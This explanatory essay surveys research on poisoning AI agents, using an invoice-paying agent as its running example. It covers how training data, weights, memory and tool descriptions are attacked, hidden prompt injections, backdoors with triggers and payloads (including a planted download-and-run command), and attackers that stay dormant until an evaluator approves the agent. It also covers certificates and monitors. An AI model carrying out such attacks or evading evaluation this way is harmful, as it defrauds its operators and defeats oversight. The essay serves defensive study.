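# Certified reasoning and defences against poisoning in AI agents

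## What an agent is made of and where it can be poisoned

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with ordinary software. The model requests an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is done. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and handle paperwork. Poisoning means corrupting something that an agent learns from or relies on: its training data, its weights (the numbers set during training that determine the model's behaviour), the documents it looks up, its memory, or the descriptions of its tools. Some defences make poisoning harder, and their designers measure by how much. Others aim for a certificate, which is a proof that a specified property holds against every attacker within stated limits. To judge either kind of defence, readers need to know what an agent's parts are and who has access to them.

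### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a firm uses an agent to handle its supplier invoices, which arrive by email. The agent opens each invoice, looks up the supplier in the firm's records, checks how it handled earlier invoices from the same supplier, and then either pays the invoice or passes it to a clerk.

Suppose a packaging supplier emails a firm a PDF invoice for €4,200. A program sends the model one long text containing the firm's standing instructions (pay approved suppliers, refer anything above €10,000 to a clerk), a list of available tools with a description of each, and the contents of the email and the PDF. The model can only produce text and has no connection to the bank or the mailbox. It writes a tool call, a short structured line that names a tool, here the supplier lookup, and gives the supplier's name as the argument. The program recognises the call, runs the lookup,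 adds the supplier's record to the text and sends everything to the model again. The model then makes a second call to fetch notes on past cases and a third to transfer €4,200 to the account on record. Finally, it writes a note for next time, saying that the invoice matched the order and was paid in full.

The harness is the program around the model. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes it as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools, keeps state and has effects outside itself. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* lists four layers in an agent (model, harness, tools and environment) and points out that a well-trained model can still be exploited through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool. For the invoice agent, the environment is the mailbox, the bank and the supplier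 websites it visits.

Retrieval and memory both bring stored text into the model's context, which is the text the model can see at a given step. In retrieval, the harness searches a collection of documents (contracts, price lists, supplier records) for passages close in meaning to the current question and adds the best matches to the context. Memory works in much the same way, except that the agent writes the entries. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) distinguishes the text of the current conversation, a store that lasts one session, a long-term store that survives between sessions, and learned habits of tool use. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the agent observes, reasons, acts and then updates its memory. Because of this update, anything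 that goes wrong in one cycle can become part of the input to a later one.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. The harness can distinguish the firm's text from the supplier's because it fetches them from different places, but the model receives a single sequence. Training can make the model give the firm's instructions more weight, but nothing in the format forces it to treat a sentence in a PDF only as data.

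A person can ignore a bad sentence from a chatbot, but a machine may execute an agent's sentence as an order. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026) contrasts the toxic text produced by a compromised chatbot with the captured computer that results from a compromised agent. In the example, the payment call is one line long, and an attacker needs to change only the account number. A completed bank transfer is hard to reverse. The rest of the session can be flawless, and the attacker needs no unusual tool because the firm wants the agent to make transfers. The attacker must know the agent's public interface, however, because the call fails with an error unless it fits the format that the harness accepts.

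### How the model gets its weights

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a developer may need 11 trillion tokens of text to train a model with 520 billion weights while using computing power efficiently, which is more text than any staff could read.

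Supervised fine-tuning uses far fewer examples, each pairing an input with a response that the developer wants the model to imitate. For agents, the examples are often recorded sessions. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) represents such a session as a list of pairs, $(o_1, a_1), \ldots, (o_T, a_T)$, where $o$ is what the agent observed at each step and $a$ is the action it took. In preference training, which comes next, people compare alternative answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer adjusts the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This adjustment is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training reinforces those that score well. For an agent, the score can also come from the task itself, such as whether a test invoice was paid to the right account.

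Different organisations often carry out these stages. In the example, an AI laboratory may have pretrained the model and a software vendor may have fine-tuned it on recordings of invoice work, while the firm only added its documents and its bank connection.

An attacker who reaches any of the training stages will often try to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular input is present. That input is the trigger, and the output or action that the attacker wants from it is the payload. Boisvert and colleagues define the backdoored agent by cases. Write $\pi(o)$ for the agent's choice of action on observing $o$, and $t$ for the trigger:

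$$\pi(o) = \begin{cases} \pi^{\dagger}(o) & \text{if } t \text{ appears in } o \\ \pi^{\star}(o) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\pi^{\star}$ is the normal, competent behaviour and $\pi^{\dagger}$ is the malicious one. In the invoice agent, the trigger might be an odd reference code in the footer of a bill, and the payload a transfer to the attacker's account. The agent handles every invoice without the code correctly, so a firm that tests it on last year's invoices will find nothing wrong. The trigger has to be rare in normal use, because otherwise testing would activate the payload.

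### Where an attacker can write

Anyone who can publish a web page can, in principle, add to the pretraining corpus. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers may be able to target these by buying some of the listed domains and replacing what the pages contain. Corruption introduced in pretraining lasts as long as the model does and passes to every product built on it. In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan stress that years may pass between planting the corruption and using it.

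Fewer people can write to the fine-tuning data, but they include some outside the developer, such as companies that sell recorded sessions and contractors who write or compare example answers. Boisvert and colleagues describe another route, which needs no access to the dataset. To save money, developers let a strong "teacher" model carry out tasks on live websites, record what it does, and train a cheaper model on the recordings. The owner of one of those sites can hide a trigger in a page, along with an instruction to take some harmful action. If the teacher obeys, the cheaper model learns from the recording to take that action when the trigger appears. The attacker can then leave out the instruction and use the trigger alone. In the running example, the vendor's teacher model practises on supplier portals, and somebody has planted a trigger and an instruction in one of them.

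Weights are files, and many developers download them from public repositories such as Hugging Face. Anyone who publishes a model there can put a backdoor in it, or in the smaller files distributed with it, such as adapters (add-on weights) and the templates that format a conversation. Vassilev and colleagues point to research in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning and additional safety training. It is therefore safest to assume that a backdoor will remain until the vendor switches to a model that isn't derived from the same weights.

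Retrieved documents are much easier for an attacker to reach. Suppliers routinely send the firm contracts and price lists, employees add files to shared folders, and if the agent can search the web, anyone who publishes there could get text to it. A poisoned document has no effect until a question matches it. It can then affect every session that retrieves it until someone removes it from the collection.

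Outsiders normally have no permission to write to the agent's memory, but the agent writes entries based on what it reads, so they can plant an entry by giving it something to read. The entry remains until someone deletes it. *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on agents at run time, describes one method, MINJA, in which an ordinary user plants records just by sending queries. Chu explains that such an entry is hard to notice afterwards because the planting looks like a normal save, the harm begins with a normal lookup, and no single session contains evidence of both.

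Tool providers supply the descriptions that explain what each tool is for. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a server offer tools, along with their descriptions, to any compatible agent. If the invoice agent uses an outside currency converter, the provider's description is in the model's context in every session, even when no foreign currency is involved, and so is any instruction hidden in it. The description can also change. *Agents of Chaos*, a systematic review (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), describes tools that behave well during inspection and differently after deployment.

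Finally, code packages are the libraries that the harness and the tools depend on. Their maintainers can alter them, and so can anyone who takes over a maintainer's account. Agents that install software for themselves add another opening, because models sometimes ask for packages that do not exist. The invented names recur, so an attacker can register one in advance. Package managers often run code during installation, so the damage may come before the agent has used the tool. Malicious code can also bypass the model entirely, for example when a library with access to the bank credentials uses them directly. Chu lists one real supply-chain incident, in which a connector for the email service Postmark leaked messages by blind copy. Removing the package ends the corruption, unless its code has already altered the machine.

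The table below uses NIST's names for the kinds of access an attacker might have. An attacker with training data control can change the training data, and one with model control can change the model. Query access lets an attacker send requests to the system, and resource control lets them change material that the model will read while working. The table uses Chu's term, "supply-chain position", for code packages, which fit none of these categories well.

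| Layer | Attacker's access | Takes effect | Lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining corpus | Training data control, by publishing on the web | When the trigger appears, or on chosen topics | Developers retire the model and its descendants |
| Fine-tuning data and recorded sessions | Training data control, or resource control over sites visited during recording | When the trigger appears | The vendor retrains from a clean starting point |
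| Weights | Model control | When the trigger appears | The firm changes to an unrelated model |
| Retrieved documents | Resource control | When a question matches the document | Someone removes the document |
| Memory | Resource control or query access | When the agent recalls the entry | Someone deletes the entry |
| Tool descriptions | Resource control, as the tool's provider | When the agent chooses or calls a tool | The firm disconnects the tool or the text changes |
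| Code packages | Supply-chain position | On installation or when the code runs | Someone removes the package and repairs its effects |

The third and fourth columns are easy to confuse. Chu sorts attacks by the delay between planting and harm: none, within one session, across sessions, or unbounded, as with a backdoor that waits for its trigger. This delay is separate from how long the corruption lasts. For example, a poisoned tool description can do harm seconds into the first session and still be in place a year later.

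Truong-Le and colleagues sorted 284 distinct attacks from 98 sources by where the attacker inserts something and what later activates it. Of the 34 attacks on memory and retrieval, 31 are delayed until recall. All 19 backdoor attacks are delayed until a trigger appears, though that is nearly true by definition. These counts cover attacks that researchers have written about and don't show how often anyone attacks working agents in these ways.

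### Injection, poisoning and plain mistakes

An agent can send money to the wrong account without being poisoned, for example by misreading a smudged digit. The security literature sets such accidents apart from attacks. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) separates threats that arise from an agent's own flaws from those that an outside adversary starts. The two may look identical in the ledger, but testing works differently for each. A clerk who checks a thousand past invoices and finds two misread digits can estimate roughly how many to expect in the next thousand, but the same check reveals almost nothing about a trigger that an attacker plans to use once.

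An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model misjudges it, such as a scanned invoice with faint marks that make the model read one amount as another. The attacker has left the model and its stored material alone, and the next invoice is unaffected. Prompt injection also works through the input, but with instructions. Text that the agent reads while working, perhaps in white letters at the bottom of a PDF, directs it to do something that its owner never asked for. Simon Willison identified this class of attack in 2022. (NIST's taxonomy also covers injection by the system's own user and calls the hidden-text kind "indirect".)

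Some attacks are hard to classify as either prompt injection or poisoning. Suppose a PDF contains a hidden instruction to record that the packaging supplier has changed banks, along with a new account number. The agent pays that day's invoice correctly but saves the note. A week later the supplier sends a genuine invoice, and the agent recalls the note and sends the money to the attacker.

Under NIST's definitions, this attack would not be poisoning, because NIST limits the word to interference with training. Writers on agents mostly use it more broadly. Truong-Le and colleagues offer a workable rule that classes an attack as memory poisoning if it can't work without the corrupted store, and as prompt injection if the store merely delivers an instruction. By that test, the second week's attack is poisoning, because without the note the agent would have paid the honest invoice correctly. The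 first week's attack was prompt injection, which was used to write the note to memory. If the instruction had diverted that day's payment and left nothing behind, it would have been only prompt injection. If the vendor had recorded the session and trained the next model on it, the same hidden text could have created a backdoor in the weights. Attacks with the same wording can therefore last for different lengths of time, depending a good deal on what the agent and its owners save.

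The usual measure for all these attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Boisvert and colleagues count each task as one attempt, and score it a success when the agent takes the malicious action using the address that the attacker chose. They also report the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes, since people would soon notice a backdoor that ruined the agent's normal work. The success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Suppose a malicious invoice works 5% of the time, and an attacker sends twenty. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. A paper could correctly report either figure as the success rate of the same attack, so it also has to state the number of samples per attempt.

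## What a security guarantee states

A success rate, whether 5% for one malicious invoice or 64% for twenty, describes an attack that somebody has already tried. A firm connecting an agent to its bank account also needs to know about attacks that nobody has tried yet. A certificate covers those too, but only within its stated limits, so how useful it is depends on those limits.

### The parts of a certificate

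Suppose a vendor promises that an attacker who adds up to three documents to the supplier files cannot change which account the invoice agent pays, provided that the harness works correctly and the existing files are genuine. The promise contains a property (the account stays the same), a budget for the attacker (three added documents) and assumptions (a working harness and genuine files). It also has a strength. As worded, it allows no exceptions, but the vendor might only be able to prove that it holds with 99.9% probability, or against attackers with limited computing power.

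The property usually takes one of two forms. Stability means that an attacker within the budget cannot change the output. Validity means that such an attacker cannot cause a particular harmful output. If three poisoned documents could make the agent refer an invoice to a clerk, but could never make it pay an unlisted account, the agent would have validity without stability. For payments, that may be all the firm needs. Stability also doesn't guarantee a correct output, since an agent that misreads an amount is stable if it would misread it whatever the attacker added.

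The budget has to match what attackers can do. A guarantee that covers up to three added documents does not protect against someone who edits an existing contract, and it is not much help when any supplier can email a hundred price lists.

The assumptions include the trusted parts, the components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. If an attacker takes over the harness, the vendor's proof is still correct but no longer applies to the agent the firm is running.

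### Five kinds of claim

A measured attack success rate is the weakest kind of claim, because other attacks can give a very different number. In *ASEval* (2026), a system that generates security tests for agents, the average failure rate rose from 22.9% with only single text inputs to 47.4% when the tests also exercised the agents' tools, stored state and multi-turn sessions. The rate for the safest agent, which ran GPT-5.4, rose from 4.2% to 15.2%. For the invoice agent, a measured result might be that 12 of 400 malicious test invoices diverted a payment.

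A statistical bound extends test results to other inputs drawn in the same way. If a firm picks 3,000 invoices at random from its normal flow and the agent handles them all correctly, the firm can say with 95% confidence that the agent mishandles less than about 0.1% of invoices in that flow. The bound applies only to invoices from the same flow. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that behavioural tests can set bounds within the conditions they cover but do not measure behaviour outside them.

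A probabilistic certificate also involves chance, but the chance comes from the defender's own random draws. It covers every attack within the budget and can be wrong only if those draws are unrepresentative. For example, the invoice agent might have a certificate, with 99.9% confidence, that no alteration of a particular scan below a certain size changes the amount the agent reads.

A deterministic certificate guarantees that a property holds with certainty, rather than with some probability. Such certificates are easier to obtain for the harness, the ordinary software around a model, than for the model itself. For example, if the harness blocks every transfer to an account missing from the supplier register, no wording in an invoice can make the agent pay an unlisted account, as long as the harness code and the register are sound.

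A cryptographic guarantee holds against attackers with limited computing power, as long as some mathematical problem is too hard for them to solve. If suppliers digitally sign their invoices and the harness checks the signatures, an outsider without a supplier's private key cannot feasibly change the account number undetected, although a dishonest supplier can still sign a fraudulent invoice.

### Randomized smoothing

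Proving anything about a large neural network by analysing it directly is hard. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that no exact method had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values that a network computes). The paper proved the best possible guarantee for randomized smoothing, a technique that avoids analysing the network.

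A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as one that reads a digit on a scanned invoice. A defender can make many copies of the scan, add random noise to each, run the classifier on all of them and take the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian, meaning each pixel's value shifts by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. An attacker who changes the scan slightly barely changes the collection of noisy copies, so they cannot change the vote counts by much.

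Let $p_A$ be the probability that the classifier gives the leading answer on a noisy copy, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. The vote then stays the same for every alteration smaller than the radius

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is $0.25 \times 2.56$, or about 0.64.

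The proof is simplest with two possible answers. If the attacker shifts the scan by $\delta$, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts by $\delta$ too. The defender knows only that the classifier gave the leading answer on a share $p_A$ of the original cloud. Cohen and colleagues therefore found the worst classifier consistent with that share, which divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Even for that classifier, the leading answer keeps a share of $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|/\sigma)$ after the shift. This share stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\| < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, and in the example that bound is again 0.64. Nobody can prove a larger radius from these probabilities alone, because a slightly larger shift changes the worst classifier's vote.

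Since the argument covers the worst possible classifier, the guarantee holds however the network was trained, even if it contains a backdoor. The firm sees only the scan that arrived, which an attacker may already have altered, but the guarantee is still useful. If the radius around that scan is 0.64 and the attacker's change was smaller than 0.64, the original scan lies inside the radius and would have produced the same answer.

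In practice nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the leading answer and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its probability. This left at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius, so the certificate is probabilistic. When the lower bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains. An attacker can cause abstentions by pushing inputs towards a tie. In the case of the invoice agent, the clerk would then have many scans to read.

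The procedure is also slow: it took 110 seconds to certify a single photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. The smoothed classifiers were both correct and certifiably stable on 49% of the test photographs at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0.

The radius limits the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with each pixel scaled from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.64 covers changing one pixel by up to 163 of 255 brightness levels, or a thousand pixels by about 5 levels each. Turning a printed 3 into an 8 might mean blackening fifty white pixels, a distance of about 7. The certificate therefore covers faint marks that a person would overlook, but does not protect against a forged digit.

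A radius is even harder to interpret for text. A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and a defender can add noise to those numbers and certify a radius around them. But the distance between two embeddings is a poor measure of how much a change matters. Changing one digit of an account number may alter a single token and send the money to a stranger. Rewording a paragraph can alter nearly every token without changing the meaning. A hidden instruction adds tokens, so the original and altered texts no longer match position by position, and the distance between them is undefined.

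A budget that counts items, such as words changed or documents added, is easier to relate to what an attacker does. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives a general form of randomized smoothing in which the noise need not be Gaussian. When applied to training labels, it gives a budget in flipped labels. Defences that train models on separate shards of the data also use voting, and some defences for agents sample the agent's memory at random.

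### Why passing tests cannot rule out a trigger

Smoothing deals with small changes to a given input. A backdoor's trigger can be any size, and the firm would like to know whether the model has one at all. Testing cannot settle this. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives a formal version of the argument, which runs as follows:

1. A tester who sees only outputs has to judge the agent by its behaviour on the inputs tried.
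2. An agent with a well-made backdoor behaves exactly like a clean agent on every input that lacks the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses the trigger, and can choose one that the tests will almost certainly not contain.
4. If no test contains the trigger, the clean agent and the backdoored agent produce the same results, so any rule for passing or failing agents treats them alike.

A tester who passes clean agents will therefore pass nearly all agents with a well-hidden backdoor. The argument fails if the backdoor disturbs ordinary work or the tester has some clue to what the trigger looks like, but a firm can't count on either.

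If each random test has a probability $\varepsilon$ of containing the trigger, then $m$ tests all miss it with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. To find it with probability $1-\eta$, the tester needs about $\ln(1/\eta)/\varepsilon$ tests. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and a 95% chance of success, that is about 3,000 tests. The 0.1% bound on the invoice agent comes from the same calculation.

Now suppose the trigger is a ten-character code of capital letters and digits. There are about $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ such codes, so even a tester who knew the format and printed a random code on every test invoice would need roughly $10^{16}$ invoices for a 95% chance of finding the right one. The attacker, who knows the code, can print it on every invoice he sends. The 0.1% bound still holds for invoices like those tested, but it does not apply to an invoice with the code on it.

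Srivastava also calculates that any method of estimating the risk from random tests has a worst-case average error of at least $(\delta L/4)(1-\varepsilon)^m$, where $\delta$ is the frequency of the trigger in real use and $L$ is the extra loss it causes, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the trigger appears in half of all real inputs, always causes total loss and is practically absent from the tests, the error is at least about 0.125, when the true risk could be anything from 0 to 0.5.

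Choosing each test in the light of earlier answers doesn't help a tester find a trigger placed at random, since every new attempt still has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of hitting it. But the error that Srivastava can prove in this case is tiny, of the order of $\varepsilon$. To show that a tester who adapts in this way could miss a trigger that is common in real use, Srivastava needs the cryptographic assumption that whoever activates the trigger holds a secret the tester cannot feasibly work out.

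Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, had already built backdoors of this sort. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that decides on loans. With a secret key, the company can tell any applicant how to change an application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it. The researchers proved that a malicious trainer can use digital signatures to add such a backdoor to any classifier. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original differ.

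"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that, for two types of model far simpler than a language model, even reading the weights and the training data does not reveal a backdoor. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the algorithm uses. Any certificate of how a model was trained must therefore count the source of random numbers among its trusted parts. The proofs rest on standard cryptographic assumptions.

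Goldwasser and colleagues also examined smoothing as a remedy. Adding noise can disable the backdoor if the defender knows how large a change the trigger involves. But a trainer who knows how much noise the defender will add can plant a backdoor whose trigger involves a larger change.

Attackers who can only poison data have less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors in which the model can learn the attacker's rule for recognising triggers only from the labels of poisoned examples. Because the model learned the rule by training on those examples, a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the poisoning does not create a backdoor. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's and defender's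 success either rose together or both stayed at chance. The defender needs examples of the trigger, which a firm with 3,000 clean test results does not have.

### An attacker who waits for approval

A theorem in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, October 2026) quantifies the harm that remains possible after an agent passes a test. In Singh's setup, an evaluator observes an agent for a while, approves it, and then stops observing. The evaluator issues what Singh calls a certificate, although it is a statistical bound on the rate of harmful events. The attacker can interfere with what the agent reads, but does nothing until the agent is approved.

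Let $p$ be the probability of a harmful event in an episode without an attack, and $v$ the probability with one. Suppose that the evaluator approves an unattacked agent with probability at least $1-\gamma$. Over $H$ unobserved episodes, the attacker can then cause an expected excess of harmful events of at least

$$H(v-p)(1-\gamma)$$

With $H = 1{,}000$, $v = 0.9$, $p = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, this is $1{,}000 \times 0.89 \times 0.95$, or about 846 additional harmful events.

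The proof compares two evaluations, one with a dormant attacker and one with no attacker, that share the same observations and the same random choices by the evaluator. They are identical until approval, so the evaluator approves both agents at the same moment, and does so with probability at least $1-\gamma$. Each later episode adds $v-p$ to the expected difference between them.

The formula does not include the number of tests. In Singh's example, excluding a harm rate one percentage point above a reference rate of 45% would take about 22,942 trials on average, compared with 40 in the original design. The attacker could wait through all of them. An evaluator who never approved anything would prevent the harm, but then the firm could not use the agent. The evaluator's bound is still valid for the period of observation, but it does not extend to the period afterwards.

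For the invoice agent, a realistic $v$ would be much lower than 0.9, because $v$ averages over all episodes, including those the attacker cannot reach. If the attacker can tamper with 2% of the invoices and succeeds with 90% of those, $v$ is about 0.028 and the excess falls from 846 to about 17 payments.

Singh tried the strategy on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated tasks. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, and the attack inserted instructions into its tools' responses to make it either transfer money to the attacker's account or change the user's password. The evaluator approved the agent in all 48 runs. Singh then split each run into two branches, gave both the same four tasks, and switched on the attack in one. The attacked branches had 96 violations in 192 tasks. The other branches had none in the 191 tasks that finished, and one task timed out.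 Counting the timeout as a violation, the attack caused 1.98 extra violations per four tasks, with a 95% interval from 1.67 to 2.29. The formula gives 2.0 for four tasks with $v = 0.5$, $p = 0$ and an approval probability of 1. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence that an attack can stay switched off through an evaluation and still work afterwards.

The attacker may not need to see the approval. In another experiment, a language model played the attacker and received only unreliable hints about whether the evaluation was over. Its average estimate of the probability that it was past the approval was 0.07 during the evaluation and 0.74 afterwards. It caused 2.07 violations per run, compared with 1.41 when the hints were coin flips. However, some outcomes were missing, and if they all counted against the effect, the difference would shrink to 0.28, with an interval that includes zero.

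After every task, Singh's monitor compares how well the record of violations fits a raised violation rate with how well it fits the accepted rate. It shuts the agent down permanently when the ratio reaches 20. Over 48 deployments with 24 task opportunities each, the monitor cut the average number of violations from 12.00 to 3.81, even though the attacker knew the rule and could see the current score. It raised no false alarms in 48 deployments without an attack.

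Much of the improvement came from the monitored agent stopping early, after an average of 12.21 tasks instead of 24. At the original violation rate, 12.21 tasks would have produced about 6.1 violations. The rest probably came from the attacker holding back to avoid a shutdown, since it attacked 68% of tasks with the monitor and 99% without it.

Singh also proves a limit on the harm any attacker can do before the shutdown, and this limit grows roughly with the square root of $H$. For 1,000 episodes, an accepted rate of 1% and a false-alarm allowance of 5%, the limit is about 133 events above the accepted rate, compared with the 846 that an unmonitored attacker could cause. But the monitor must receive the true outcome of each task before the next one begins. A firm might discover a diverted payment only when the supplier asks for its money weeks later, and by then the agent could have paid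 hundreds of other invoices.

The theorem assumes that the attacker can make the agent look completely unattacked during the evaluation, learns of the approval before acting, and can still interfere afterwards. It also assumes that nobody revokes the approval. Singh gives a more exact result, that waiting for approval is the attacker's best strategy against one particular test, but cautions that anyone applying it to poisoned memory or to backdoors planted only in training must first show that its assumptions hold. One assumption is that an intervention has no lasting effect on later episodes, but a false note in the agent's memory does have such an effect. An attacker who planted a trigger in training and can still email invoices to the firm has the continuing access that the basic theorem requires, but one who has lost contact with the firm does not. A backdoor left to activate by itself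 would need a separate analysis.

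## How much poison an attacker needs

The budget in a certificate should be at least as large as the smallest amount of poison that works in an attack. Researchers look for that amount by planting backdoors in their own models, using less and less poison until the backdoor no longer works. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a better attack might have worked with the same amount of poison.

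### Poisoned documents in pretraining

Earlier work on pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. This would make large models hard to poison, because they train on so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). In the main comparison, each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained each combination of settings three times, for a total of 72 models.

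The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. It worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The effect was about the same across sizes despite this difference.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The fine-tuning backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

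Gibberish from the invoice agent would be of limited use to a thief, because the harness would find no valid tool call and somebody would investigate. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviour needs more poison, and whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later stages that turn a model into a working assistant.

### A malicious command that survives training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the Qwen3 design and 100 billion tokens of web text. They then used fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data, to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. Because the attacker can rewrite the script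 at any time, this one fixed command lets them do anything the agent has permission to do.

The attacker in this study can only add text to the pretraining corpus, and doesn't know how the developer will train the model afterwards or what harness it will run in. In the main experiments, the poison made up 0.1% of the corpus, or 100 million tokens. That is roughly 500,000 documents of the average length in the study's smaller runs.

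Hu and colleagues tried two triggers. One was a rare string of punctuation, which the attacker has to put somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the name "anthropic", chosen to represent a company an attacker might target. A user at that company would type such a path during normal work, so the attacker would not have to send anything. For the invoice agent, the equivalent would be a folder named after a particular supplier.

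| Trigger | Model size | Prompts with at least one hit in 32 samples | Hits per single sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Ordinary file path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary file path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |

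The researchers ran each agent 32 times on each of about 1,000 prompts. In the third column, a prompt counts as a success if the malicious command appeared in at least one of the 32 outputs. That measure suits an attacker who gets many tries. The last column is more useful to a firm that wants to know how likely a given task is to go wrong.

The two columns also show that successes are concentrated in certain prompts. In one of the 4-billion-parameter models, the rare string worked in 3.96% of samples. If that rate applied equally to every prompt, 32 samples would include at least one success for about 73% of prompts. The actual figure was 20%, so most prompts are nearly immune and a minority are quite vulnerable. An attacker who fails with one kind of task may gain little by repeating it, and a firm that tests only a few kinds of task could miss the vulnerable ones.

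Ordinary quality checks did not expose the poison. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. After all the training, the poisoned models chose the right first word of a command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. Models trained without poison never produced the malicious command.

The gap between the two triggers, 92.7% for file paths and 10.5% for the rare string, is harder to interpret because some of it may come from the tasks. The file-path prompts were requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is natural. The researchers deliberately left such requests out of the rare-string prompts. In the controls, which were ordinary command-line requests and the rare-string tasks with the trigger removed, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06%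 of samples. The controls did not include setup requests that mention another company's path, so it is unclear how much of the 92.7% depends on the company name.

How well a given amount of poison works depends on how the poison is written. All these figures are for the more effective of two ways of writing it. With the other, the same 100 million tokens gave success rates on the largest model of 3.2% for the file path and 0.0% for the rare string, again counting 32 samples per prompt.

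### Count or share

It matters whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training corpus or a fixed number of tokens. Vassilev and colleagues give a figure of 11 trillion tokens for a very large model. Poisoning 0.1% of that corpus would take 11 billion tokens, whereas 420,000 tokens, if that number is enough at any scale, would be about 0.000004% of it.

Souly and colleagues have the better evidence on whether success depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus, because they changed the size of the corpus while holding the number fixed. The main runs by Hu and colleagues can't separate the two, since every model trained on the same amount of text. Some of their smaller runs can in principle, because they put 50,000 documents with the rare-string trigger into corpora of 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens, one for each model size. Success rates should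 be similar across these runs if the number matters, and should fall as the corpus grows if the share matters, unless the larger models' greater susceptibility offsets the fall. The rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, which follow no simple pattern.

Chance probably explains much of this. Each of those results comes from a single training run, and repeated runs vary widely. Among three 1.7-billion-parameter models with the file-path trigger and 0.1% poison, success rates ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

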